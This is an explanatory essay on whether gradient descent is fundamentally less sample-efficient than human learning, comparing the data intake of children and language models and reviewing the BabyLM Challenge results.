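# Whether gradient descent is fundamentally less sample-efficient than learning within a lifetime in the brain

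## What is being compared

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a given task. By this measure, people do much better than artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognisers and self-driving cars. A child learns its first language from the talk it hears, and a teenager can drive after some weeks of practice, while engineers train networks for the same tasks on more words and more miles of driving than a person could get through in many lifetimes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts the difference at a factor of thousands to millions.

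Nearly all of these networks learn by gradient descent, which changes a network a little at a time in whatever direction reduces its error. Nobody knows the brain's learning procedure in comparable detail, but it is probably different, so gradient descent is an obvious possible explanation for any difference in how much data the two need. A newborn brain and an untrained network also differ in their starting state, size, measure of success and kind of experience, and any of these could explain the difference too.

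### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, uses the weights to multiply and combine it over many layers, and produces an output, such as "dog, 80%". At the start of training, the weights are random and the outputs are useless. Improving them requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong an output is.

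The smallest possible model has one weight, w, and predicts y as w times x. Suppose that w is 1, the training example is x = 2, y = 6, and the loss is the squared error. The prediction is 2, so the loss is 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Here it is −16, so raising w lowers the loss. One step of gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from w. At a learning rate of 0.01, w goes from 1 to 1.16 and the loss falls from 16 to about 13.5. In a real network, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient for billions of weights at once, and each step changes all of them a little.

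A larger step, with a learning rate of 0.125, would have taken w straight to 3 and the loss to zero. But suppose the next example is x = 1, y = 2, which w = 2 fits. Steps that fitted each example in full would move w back and forth between 3 and 2 forever. Small steps average over many examples, but any one example then has little effect on w.

In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a batch of examples. With 1,000 labelled photographs and batches of 50, one epoch (a single pass through the data) takes 20 steps. Ten epochs take 200 steps but still use only 1,000 photographs, which is the number that matters for sample efficiency.

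Language models go through several stages of training by gradient descent. Pretraining is the first and largest. The network learns from a huge collection of text, divided into tokens that are on average a little shorter than an English word, to predict each token from the ones before it. For example, if the text says "The capital of France is Paris", a gradient step raises the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialized dataset, such as a few thousand contracts paired with good summaries.

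In reinforcement learning, a network tries something and receives a score, with no model answers to copy. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the simplest form to Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A model working on a mathematics problem may take many thousands of steps to produce a solution, and the score for that solution is then used to train every step. Until the score arrives, the model learns nothing. A value function, which is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, can let the model learn sooner. Sutskever's example is chess, where a player who has just lost a piece needn't finish the game to know that something went wrong.

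During in-context learning, a trained network adapts to examples in its input without any change to its weights. The adaptation is lost when the input is removed. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described an early example to Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential*, in which researchers typed in a list of house prices and floor areas and the model continued the pattern, doing a rough linear regression on numbers that were not in its training data.

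### What a prior is worth

A prior is whatever a learner assumes before it gets the data, whether that was inherited, designed in or learned earlier. For one simple kind of learning problem, an exact formula connects the prior to the amount of data. Mohri proves it in a few lines in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*.

The task is to learn a rule that answers yes or no. The learner picks from a finite set of candidate rules, H, and the true rule is somewhere in that set. Examples come at random from the same source as the later test cases, and the learner may return any rule that fits all of them. Let ε be the error rate one is prepared to accept on the test and δ the accepted chance of ending up with something worse. Then this many examples suffice:

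m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

In the proof, a rule is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

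With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a learner needs about 99 examples for a set of 1,000 hypotheses and about 6,960 for a set of 2^1000. The same learner with the narrower prior therefore gets the same guarantee from 70 times less data. Each halving of the set, which can be thought of as one bit of prior knowledge, saves about seven examples.

Mohri gives a more concrete example, in which ten yes/no features describe each object and every rule must be a conjunction, such as "has fur and does not have horns". A rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible rules, and with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.02 the formula gives a requirement of 149 examples. Allowing every possible yes/no rule on those ten features increases the number of rules to 2^1024 and the requirement to about 7,140 examples.

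The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, which may be more than the learner needs, and Mohri notes that the formula is loose when H is large. The 70 is therefore the ratio between two sufficient numbers, and the ratio between the numbers actually needed could be smaller. Also, a narrow prior helps only if it is right. A learner restricted to conjunctions will never learn "has fur or has horns, but not both", however long it trains.

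The formula doesn't include the learning procedure, so any method that returns a rule consistent with the examples gets the same guarantee. A measured 70-fold difference in the data that a brain and a network need therefore can't, on its own, rule out that they use the same procedure.

### Childhood or evolution

Comparing a person with a network fairly requires deciding which part of the network's history corresponds to which part of the person's. The two main proposals lead to very different conclusions about the gap in sample efficiency.

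The more familiar alignment matches pretraining to childhood. The network starts ignorant and becomes competent through experience, as a child does, and the researchers' redesign of networks from year to year corresponds to evolution. All the training data then counts against the network's sample efficiency. Patel defends this alignment by arguing that evolution can't have handed down the equivalent of a trained network, because he puts the human genome at three gigabytes and the weights of a leading model at terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good loss functions and hyperparameters (the settings that designers fix before training, such as the number of layers), and that the equivalent of training the weights still happens within one life.

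If anything, his figure is too high, since three billion DNA letters with four possible values each come to about 750 megabytes. But the argument only rules out a genome that stores finished weights. The genome could still encode a strong prior, because a short instruction can exclude an enormous number of hypotheses. In Mohri's example, the two-word instruction "only conjunctions" cuts 2^1024 rules down to 59,049. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that the wiring of an animal's brain is far too complex for the genome to list connection by connection, so the genome must hold a compressed version. On his account, this inherited structure lets young animals learn so fast.

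The other proposal, from Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, matches gradient descent with evolution and in-context learning with what a person learns in a lifetime. Evolution and pretraining are both slow and resource-intensive, both compress a vast amount of experience into a compact store, and both can lose an old ability while acquiring a new one. They are also mathematically similar, since under certain assumptions natural selection moves the average trait along the gradient of fitness. During in-context learning, a trained network takes in a stream of tokens and changes its behaviour at once, much as a person does.

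The blogger gibipara92 also compared gradient descent to evolution, in the days of GPT-3, starting from a nephew who recognises dogs after meeting two. His ancestors had met many, and those who were slow to recognise a wolf left fewer descendants. The blogger claims only that gradient descent and evolution play the same role, and grants that their mechanisms have almost nothing in common.

On this view, we should compare what a model learns from its prompt with what a person learns in a lifetime, and leave out the trillions of training tokens just as we leave out the experience of our ancestors. Buckman acknowledges that the analogy fits badly in two ways, since language models already have more parameters than the genome has room for, and a model starts a conversation knowing much more than a baby does.

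Several researchers take positions between the two. In *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Patel that pretraining is a "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point that evolution reached by other means. Patel objected that pretraining supplies knowledge, whereas evolution supplies an algorithm for finding it. Karpathy answered that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds the internal machinery for learning in context. He suspects that the facts partly get in the way. Amodei places pretraining between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning, but he told Patel that the difference in sample efficiency is real and that he can't fully explain it. Sutskever sees some likeness to both childhood and evolution but thinks that pretraining has no true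 human counterpart.

These mixed versions seem closer to the truth. No genome encodes the capital of France, so at least part of pretraining corresponds to what a person learns within a lifetime. In Karpathy's example, a zebra foal runs after its mother within minutes of birth. A network with random weights could not do this, so part of pretraining has to supply what animals inherit through evolution. Nobody has a good way to estimate how large each part is.

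One of Patel's arguments keeps some force even if pretraining only catches up with evolution. In that case, a pretrained network should learn each further skill from about as little data as an educated adult needs, yet AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce training examples for a single skill. Buckman could reply that this fine-tuning counts as more evolution, and that the fair test is whether the network can learn the skill from its input. Patel asked Amodei why, if learning from the input works so well, anyone builds elaborate training exercises to teach models to use ordinary office software. Amodei answered that the aim is broad generalisation, as it was in pretraining, and that no one expects to cover every skill. That explains the purpose of the exercises, but not why a good learner would need so many.

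### The positions, and three meanings of "fundamentally"

Sutskever holds that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He told Patel that evolution might explain human skill at seeing and moving, but that mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so people may just have better machine learning. (One could reply with gibipara92's point that human brains find things like telephones easy to learn because people design them for other people. The same may be true of programming languages.) Patel thinks that humans are on a different curve, one that larger versions of current models won't reach. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist by background who runs Convergent Research, told Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that he had a hunch the field has neglected loss functions. He suggested that evolution may have built many specific ones, which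 switch on in different brain areas at different ages.

Marblestone draws on Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a mostly innate part that steers the learning part. Byrnes also argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could match a human learner, even with the same experience. A 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, however, argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, networks that are much smaller than a brain, and known techniques that could narrow it but that developers of language models have had little reason to use.

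Some of this disagreement is about what "fundamentally" means. The word may refer to the gradient update itself. On that reading, the claim is that the same network, with the same starting weights, loss and data, would learn more from each example under a better rule for changing its weights. *A call for intrinsic learning* leans this way. It attributes extreme sample inefficiency partly to the reliance on gradient descent as a process outside the system's own thinking, but it argues for a change of direction and does not measure one rule against another.

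The word may also refer to current training recipes. Marblestone's hunch fits this reading, because gradient descent could still train a network with a richer set of loss functions. He even thinks the brain might run a crude form of backpropagation. The LessWrong post fits too. Its author thinks the brain almost certainly does not use backpropagation, but the post's remedies (larger networks, planning with a learned model of the world, repeated use of the same data) mostly leave the update rule unchanged. If the fault is in the recipe, it may be deep and hard to fix, but fixing it would not require replacing gradient descent.

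The strongest version of the claim is that no system gradient descent can produce will learn as efficiently as a person. This covers a trained network's in-context learning as well as its training, so it doesn't follow from inefficient training alone. Evolution, for example, spends whole lifetimes on each trial, yet it produced the human brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* models this as two nested loops, with evolution as the outer loop and an animal's own learning as the inner one. A slow outer loop can build a fast inner loop, and whether gradient descent has done so, or could, is a separate question from how many tokens its training used.

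Sutskever is hard to place among these readings. He told Patel that human learning suggests some machine-learning principle that he has opinions on, but that circumstances make it hard to discuss them in detail.

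## How much data people and networks use

### Words

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At fifteen waking hours a day, that comes to roughly 200 million words by age eighteen. He estimates that a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he puts at close to a million times as much. The ratio reaches a million at 200 trillion tokens, in the upper part of his range, and is 100,000 at 20 trillion.

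Patel's figure for people may be somewhat high. Researchers in the Denver area put small recorders in the clothes of 329 children between two months and four years old, and software counted the adult words in some 3,200 twelve-hour recordings. The children were within earshot of about 12,300 adult words a day, or a little over 1,000 an hour, half of Patel's rate. If that continued, a child would hear 54 million words by age 12 and 81 million by 18. The count leaves out television and other children's talk, and nobody in the sample was old enough to read, so the true total for a teenager is probably higher. The count also varies widely between families. In another set of recordings, of two- to four-year-olds, it ranged from 3,177 to 45,478 words a day. Children in quiet homes learn to speak too, so children must need much less talk than they hear on average.

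The LessWrong post that attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons lists the training set sizes of four open models from 2024 and 2025: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. At three-quarters of a word per token, the two human totals are about 108 million tokens (from the recordings) and 270 million (from Patel). The models therefore trained on roughly 55,000 to 370,000 times as many tokens as a person. Newer models may well have used more, but Patel gives no source for the figure of hundreds of trillions.

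But this ratio only compares intake, and the two learners end up with different abilities. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens covers programming, law, medicine and dozens of languages. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on why networks and brains have different strengths, points out that even a weak language model of 2024 had a far wider range of knowledge than any one person. Very small models seem to beat people at predicting the next token, but much larger ones still make blatant mistakes that people don't. The ratio would measure sample efficiency only if a network needed the whole corpus to talk as well as a twelve-year-old. Training networks on child-sized amounts of text is a better way to test whether it does.

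### What the eyes add

A word count leaves out everything else a child sees, hears and touches. Yann LeCun (2024) made the best-known attempt to include sight, in slides for a talk at Harvard. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years. Two million nerve fibres run from its eyes to its brain, and LeCun assumes that each carries 10 bytes a second, which gives a total of 1.1 × 10^15 bytes. A language model trained on 10^13 tokens, at two bytes each, takes in 2 × 10^13 bytes. By this estimate, the four-year-old has taken in more than fifty times as much data as the model, and passed the model's total after about 300 waking hours.

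LeCun's assumption that each optic nerve fibre carries 10 bytes (80 bits) a second is the doubtful part of his estimate. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006) measured the rate in guinea pigs. The researchers showed a retina short films of natural scenes, 60 to 100 times each, and recorded the electrical spikes of its ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. To find how much information the spikes carried about a film, they took the total variation in each cell's spikes and subtracted the noise, which is the variation that did not recur at every showing. Each cell carried between 6 and 13 bits a second, depending on its type, and all 100,000 cells together carried about 875,000. A human retina has about ten times as many cells, so its output is roughly 10 million bits a second, or about 10 bits per fibre.

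The author of the LessWrong post redid the sum for a twelve-year-old with the lower rate. A million fibres at 10 bits a second make 10 million bits, and the second eye adds only a fifth to that, because both eyes see nearly the same scene. Over 200 million waking seconds, the total is 2.4 × 10^15 bits. For text, the author took 40 trillion tokens of four characters each and counted one bit of information per character, because English is so predictable. That gives 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so the child's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much as the corpus holds. Other combinations of assumptions give quite different answers:

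| Rate of visual input, to age 12 | Text corpus | Vision divided by text |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's | 10 trillion tokens, 16 bits each | about 170 |
| LeCun's | 40 trillion tokens, 16 bits each | about 43 |
| From Koch and colleagues | 40 trillion tokens, 16 bits each | about 4 |
| From Koch and colleagues | 40 trillion tokens, 4 bits each | about 15 |

LeCun seems to have lowered his figure since. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives a version of his argument in which the internet's text and a four-year-old's visual input are each about 10^14 bytes. His original calculation gives that number if each fibre carries one byte a second.

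Even 15 is probably too high. Koch and colleagues treated the cells as independent, though they acknowledge that neighbouring cells partly repeat one another. They also looked for patterns only in stretches of spikes up to 40 milliseconds long, so they counted a wall that stays in view for ten minutes again and again. One bit per character, by contrast, is what remains of text after removing nearly everything a good reader could have guessed. The calculation therefore compares lightly compressed vision with heavily compressed text.

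The rate per cell is also uncertain. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites measurements of 13 to 21 bits a second in guinea pigs, but only 2 to 3 in rabbits shown flashing spots. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, puts the retina's output at a million bits a second and estimates that only 10,000 of these reach the layer of the visual cortex where the signal arrives. A twelve-year-old's visual total is about equal to the text corpus if counted at the higher rate, and about an eightieth of it at the lower. Nobody has settled which of these points in the pathway should be compared with text.

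The deeper problem is that most sensory data is redundant. Suppose a sensor records once a second whether it is raining, producing 86,400 bits a day. If the day begins dry and the rain starts twice and stops twice, the whole record can be reconstructed from four times of day, which take 17 bits each, or 68 bits in total. Most of what a child sees is similarly redundant, since the kitchen looks almost the same from one second to the next. For this reason, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* dismisses the raw bit rate of the senses as meaningless. It adds that attempts to measure the content of images, video or sound usually give the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that small networks learn these kinds of data easily.

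*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) relays LeCun's answer that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a network trains itself by predicting one part of its input from another, which works only if the parts are related. This answer has some merit. A network can learn from film that a ball rolling behind a sofa comes out on the other side, because films of balls are predictable. But it learns much less from the thousandth such film than from the first few, and a count of bits gives them all the same weight.

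Counting in tokens makes the child's intake look smaller again. Patel thinks all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, while the LessWrong author thinks they plausibly match or exceed a frontier corpus by age 12. A hundred billion tokens over eighteen years is about 280 for each waking second. Matching a corpus of 40 trillion tokens by age 12 would take 200,000 a second. If an image is worth a few hundred or a thousand tokens, that is hundreds of new images every second, so Patel's figure looks closer. Byrnes noted in the comments on the post that many frontier models also train on images, and a fair count would have to add those to the network's total.

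### Blind and deaf people

The abilities of people born blind suggest that large amounts of visual data don't explain why people learn quickly. Byrnes estimates that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data going to the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%, though he warns that he hadn't double-checked these figures. Yet he thinks people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as clever and competent as everyone else, except at tasks that directly need the missing sense. Patel makes the same argument.

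By the estimate above, a sighted twelve-year-old has received 15 times as much data as the text corpus holds, while a blind one, with 99% of the bits gone, has received about a seventh as much as the corpus. If a hundredfold cut in data reduces general ability so little, the volume of sensory data can't be what makes human learning efficient. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* describes the facts a little less favourably for this argument, saying that deaf and blind people do much worse at language tasks but that their fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) often remains normal. The argument depends only on the claim about fluid intelligence.

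Blindness removes a great deal of sensory data but much less knowledge, because the senses overlap so much. A blind child can learn by touch that a cup has a far side, stays where she puts it and falls when she lets go. She also hears sighted people talk about what they see, and her brain evolved in animals with eyes, so she may have inherited some of the benefit of their sight.

The argument doesn't rule out a more modest claim about the senses. According to the LessWrong author, a child learns most of what a word means before hearing it. When somebody points at a striped animal and says "zebra", she already has a notion of animals and how they move, so she only has to attach a label. A network trained on text alone has to work out what a zebra is from the words that appear around "zebra". A deafblind child gets the same head start through her hands. This head start might explain some of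 the difference in word counts, even though it requires very few bits.

Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, yet their intelligence is just as general. The lower word count seems right for young deaf children, who can take in signs only while looking at the person signing and still become fluent. It is less obvious for adults, because an hour's reading at 250 words a minute comes to 15,000 words, more than the children in Denver heard from adults in twelve hours.

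### Driving and StarCraft

Both Patel and LeCun use the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. The LessWrong author reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously on public roads, and that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. Those distances are about 330,000 and 17 million times the teenager's 600 miles.

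The teenager has spent sixteen years learning how objects move before she starts to drive. Patel counts all those years as training data and still finds a gap of three to four orders of magnitude. Sixteen years contain about 88,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles took 330 million hours, about 3,800 times as long, which fits Patel's range. Waymo's 200 million miles took under 7 million hours, only about 76 times as long. Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, and each billion would add about 380 times her waking hours. The Tesla and Waymo totals are miles driven, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those miles contributed to training. Much of the driving was presumably on uneventful motorway.

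The LessWrong author wrote that people are "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run," rather than learning to drive in thirty hours. Byrnes agreed that the usual comparison is unfair, but said he had meant that no known general-purpose learning algorithm could drive like a person after the equivalent of eighteen years of wandering around virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by thirty hours in a real car. He argued that if such an algorithm existed, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

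The author granted that a few ideas are still missing, especially about how to train a world model (a learned predictor of what happens next) whose knowledge carries over to new situations. But the author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving, perhaps with a few ordinary training techniques added. This larger version would need over a thousand times more memory than Tesla's current on-board hardware, which has 16 gigabytes. That is enough for about 32 billion weights, while the brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells).

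This imagined system would learn from two years of driving, which is far more than the teenager's thirty hours but far less than the teenager's eighteen years of life, so it would need less total experience. No one has built it. The size of a car's computer explains why no company sells such a system, but not why nobody has demonstrated one on a larger machine. The cost of training might explain that. Byrnes's argument is better supported for now, but it relies on the fact that nobody has succeeded, which could have causes other than a missing algorithm.

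In StarCraft II, a strategy game played in real time, a person can become competitive in well under a year. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, first learned to imitate 971,000 human games. At about ten minutes each, those add up to 18.5 years of play. It then improved by playing against versions of itself. DeepMind did not report the length of this stage in years of play, so the LessWrong author worked it out from other figures in the AlphaStar paper. Twelve training set-ups ran for 44 days, each receiving about 25,000 new game steps a second, and a step covered about 0.369 seconds of game time:

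12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2 × 10^11 seconds, or about 13,300 years.

The figure of 25,000 new steps a second is partly an interpretation. Each set-up processed 50,000 steps a second and used all its data twice, which the author takes to mean that half the steps were new. The total divided among the twelve set-ups is about 1,100 years of nonstop play each. A person who played eight hours a day for a year would accumulate a third of a year of play, so each set-up played at least 3,300 times as much as that person.

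This count leaves out what people learn from each other. By reading guides and watching experts, a new player can pick up in an afternoon what took thousands of other players years to find out. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests comparing the number of games that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, played in training with all the games that human professionals have ever played, and lists this among the comparisons in which networks do about as well as people. That comparison seems to favor the network too much, since no single player has absorbed all those games. But AlphaStar also got some human knowledge from its imitation stage, and it still went on to play for thousands of years. Self-play needs only computing time, so DeepMind had little reason to stop at the smallest amount that would have worked.

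### The cost of one more skill

All these comparisons have the same problem, which is that the person starts with prior experience and the network usually doesn't. Patel's argument from marginal data avoids this problem because it considers the hundreds of experts hired to teach one more skill to a network that is already pretrained. He points to job openings at Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data. The companies seek specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and people for dozens of other narrow jobs. The people hired write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning.

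The model then has to practise. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, but with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, the model attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. This only works if some attempts succeed, which is why the companies also need the experts' examples. If the model's chance of a correct solution is 1 in 10,000, a thousand attempts will usually all fail, and the model will learn nothing from them. If the examples first raise the chance to 1 in 50, a thousand attempts will contain about twenty successes.

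A thousand attempts can give a model very little information. If each attempt is scored only as right or wrong, and 2% are right, a score carries about 0.14 bits on average, so a thousand scores carry about 140 bits. A 500-word page carries around 2,700 bits, at the four bits per token used above. A student who reads a worked solution therefore receives far more information than the model gets from all thousand scores. Part of the difference in practice comes from the kind of feedback, and doesn't show that the model makes worse use of a given piece of information.

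The experts' examples are harder to explain away, because they contain full solutions. One answer is that AI companies are buying more than a person would need. An employee has to polish documents for one office, but a model has to do it reliably for every office that uses it, with all their different templates and habits. Hundreds of experts supply that variety. Patel himself explains why the companies can afford it. It would be absurd to train a human programmer by having her read every public repository on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, because she would be old before she finished and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can read it all, and the company spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

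The LessWrong author makes a similar point about pretraining. Internet text is plentiful, and adding more of it has usually been cheaper than getting a model to learn more from each page, so developers have had little reason to use less. The amount of data a company uses is therefore only an upper limit on what its model needs.

This applies better to web text than to expert examples, which are expensive. Patel says that the industry producing them earns billions of dollars a year, and a developer who could reach the same standard with a tenth of the examples would save a great deal of money. He also cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks this shows that data drives most of the progress, because competitors can copy a model's answers through its public interface but can't copy the tricks used to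 train it. The inference is loose, since training methods also spread through papers and through staff who change employers. The amount spent on expert examples is better evidence that today's models need many examples for each new skill, at least with current training methods, but it doesn't show how few would be enough. A company in a hurry may sensibly buy ten times more examples than it needs, because research into better learning might fail and more examples will almost certainly help.

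## Networks trained on what a young animal or child receives

Several academic groups have directly tested how little data a network can learn from. They estimate or record the input a child or newborn animal receives, train a network on that alone, and compare the network's abilities with those of the child or animal.

### A hundred million words

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on no more words than a child hears. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues organised the first round in 2023 and describe it in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). They started from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, and rounded up to 100 million. That was the limit for the Strict track. The limit for the Strict-Small track was 10 million words, about what a child hears in its first two to five years. A little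 over half of the corpus they supplied was speech or scripted dialogue, much of it film subtitles. Only 5% was talk addressed to small children, because researchers have transcribed fewer than 10 million words of such talk.

BLiMP, the main test of grammar, consists of sentence pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. GLUE is a set of reading tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and entrants fine-tuned their models on each task first. MSGS measures which rule a model learns when two rules fit the fine-tuning data. For example, the data might label "The big dog barked" yes and "A dog barked" no. The rule could be "contains an adjective" or "contains the word 'the'", and the model's answer to "A big dog barked" shows which one it learned. A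 score of 1 means it always learned the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always learned the superficial one.

| Model, 2023 | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% | 0.26 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% | 78% | 0.47 |
| Best baseline | 100 million words | 75% | 70% | 0.13 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 74% | 0.29 |
| Best baseline | 10 million words | 63% | 62% | 0.10 |

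ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both tracks. It learns by filling in masked words from the text on either side, and each layer receives a weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier layers. Trained on 100 million words, it did about as well on grammar as Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion weights and some 15,000 times as much training text. The best entry came within about 3% of human performance on BLiMP, so a network doesn't need trillions of tokens to tell grammatical English from ungrammatical.

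Llama 2 did better than ELC-BERT on GLUE, even though ELC-BERT was fine-tuned and Llama 2 had only the examples in its prompt to learn from. The MSGS result is more surprising, because earlier work had found that networks of a similar design needed more than a billion words before they favoured grammatical rules at all.

Every network in the table learned by gradient descent, yet ELC-BERT with 10 million words beat the organisers' best baseline with 100 million on all three tests, so a better training recipe improved results more than ten times the data did. Part of that recipe was repetition, since the baselines made 20 passes over their text, while ELC-BERT made over 450 in the Strict track and over 2,000 in Strict-Small. Making 450 passes over 100 million words means processing 45 billion words, which would take a child who heard 7 million a year more than 6,000 years to hear. Wilcox (2025),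 another account from the organisers, concludes that human-scale text is enough for robust linguistic generalisations, but that no model has yet reached them by cognitively plausible means.

GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, was trained both to fill in masked words and to predict the next word. More passes over the training data again gave better results that year. The organisers of the next round therefore limited the total number of words a model could see in training, counting repeats, to 1 billion in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, or ten passes over a full-sized corpus (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

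The limit allows a cleaner comparison. Charpentier and colleagues trained GPT-BERT on 10 million words and GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, on 100 million, with ten passes each. They scored three versions of GPT-BERT in two ways each, and the six averages over the language tasks ranged from 54.0 to 57.3. Four were above GPT-2's 55.4, so GPT-BERT roughly made up for a tenfold cut in data without extra passes. However, the organisers call their GPT-2 a naive baseline, and better settings might have improved its score.

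Progress has been slower since then. The winning Strict entry in 2025, a diffusion model, scored 58.4, well below GPT-BERT's best score of 63.0. In Strict-Small, the winning entry raised the record from 57.3 to 58.3 by masking the words the model predicted badly. The fourth round is still running and keeps the ten-pass limit. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in early May was 80.75%, lower than ELC-BERT's 85% in 2023. The limit probably explains some of the drop, but the training text has also changed, and the 2023 organisers removed test sentences with rare words.

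### What child-sized text leaves out

Networks trained on this much text learn very little about the world. EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge, compares probabilities much as BLiMP does. An item might check whether a model rates "Ben has the keys" above "Ann has the keys" after "Ann gave Ben the keys". The model in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) had the highest EWoK score in the Strict track when the paper appeared, at 59.54%, where guessing gives 50%. With 10 million words, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports EWoK scores of about chance, between 49% and 51%, for its own model and the two official baselines. On a task that requires tracking what is in which box, its model scored 16% and GPT-2 scored 19%, both below the 20% expected from guessing among five possible answers.

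Askari and colleagues, whose paper won an award at the 2025 workshop, tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer, and compared the results with children's. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children. Children have also taken part in conversations and handled objects such as keys and boxes, so the same quantity of text alone would probably teach a network less.

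So far, adding pictures has not helped as expected. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) introduced a corpus that pairs images with text, but no entry in that round's image track beat the organisers' baselines. In 2025, the track's only entry averaged 49.0 on the language tasks, against 55.8 for the better baseline. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the track's design is partly to blame, because entrants had to use image data that another network had already processed. The pictures are also captioned photographs, which have little in common with what a toddler sees.

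BabyLM treats pretraining as the counterpart of childhood, so its networks start from random weights. On Buckman's view, pretraining corresponds to evolution, so these networks have to cover both evolution and childhood with 100 million words. One finding from 2025 fits his view quite well. The organisers wanted to replace fine-tuning with prompts, but the networks had trained on too little text for in-context learning to work reliably. They cite evidence that the internal mechanisms for it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, around 20 to 40 times the size of the Strict corpus. If in-context learning is the proper counterpart of a child's learning, BabyLM stops training its networks before they can reliably learn in that way.

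### Order and content

Children hear simple sentences before complicated ones, and many entrants have tried to copy this with a curriculum, which presents the training data in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams used one. They sorted sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how badly another model predicted them, and some enlarged the vocabulary or made the training task harder during training. Most found no consistent improvement. Martinez and colleagues tested a range of curricula against careful controls and found no general benefit. Curricula were again the most popular approach in 2025, and the best results again came from changes to the architecture or the training task.

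In most of the exceptions, the order depends on the model's own errors. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, conclude that hand-made orders don't reliably help but that orders based on the model's current state have a substantial effect. They count the 2025 masking method as one of the latter. In 2026, the curriculum in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* raised the score on a supplementary test of dialogue and questions by 8.5 points but slightly lowered accuracy on BLiMP itself. These results are weak evidence about whether order matters to children, since a list sorted by sentence length is a poor imitation of a parent who adjusts to what the child already understands.

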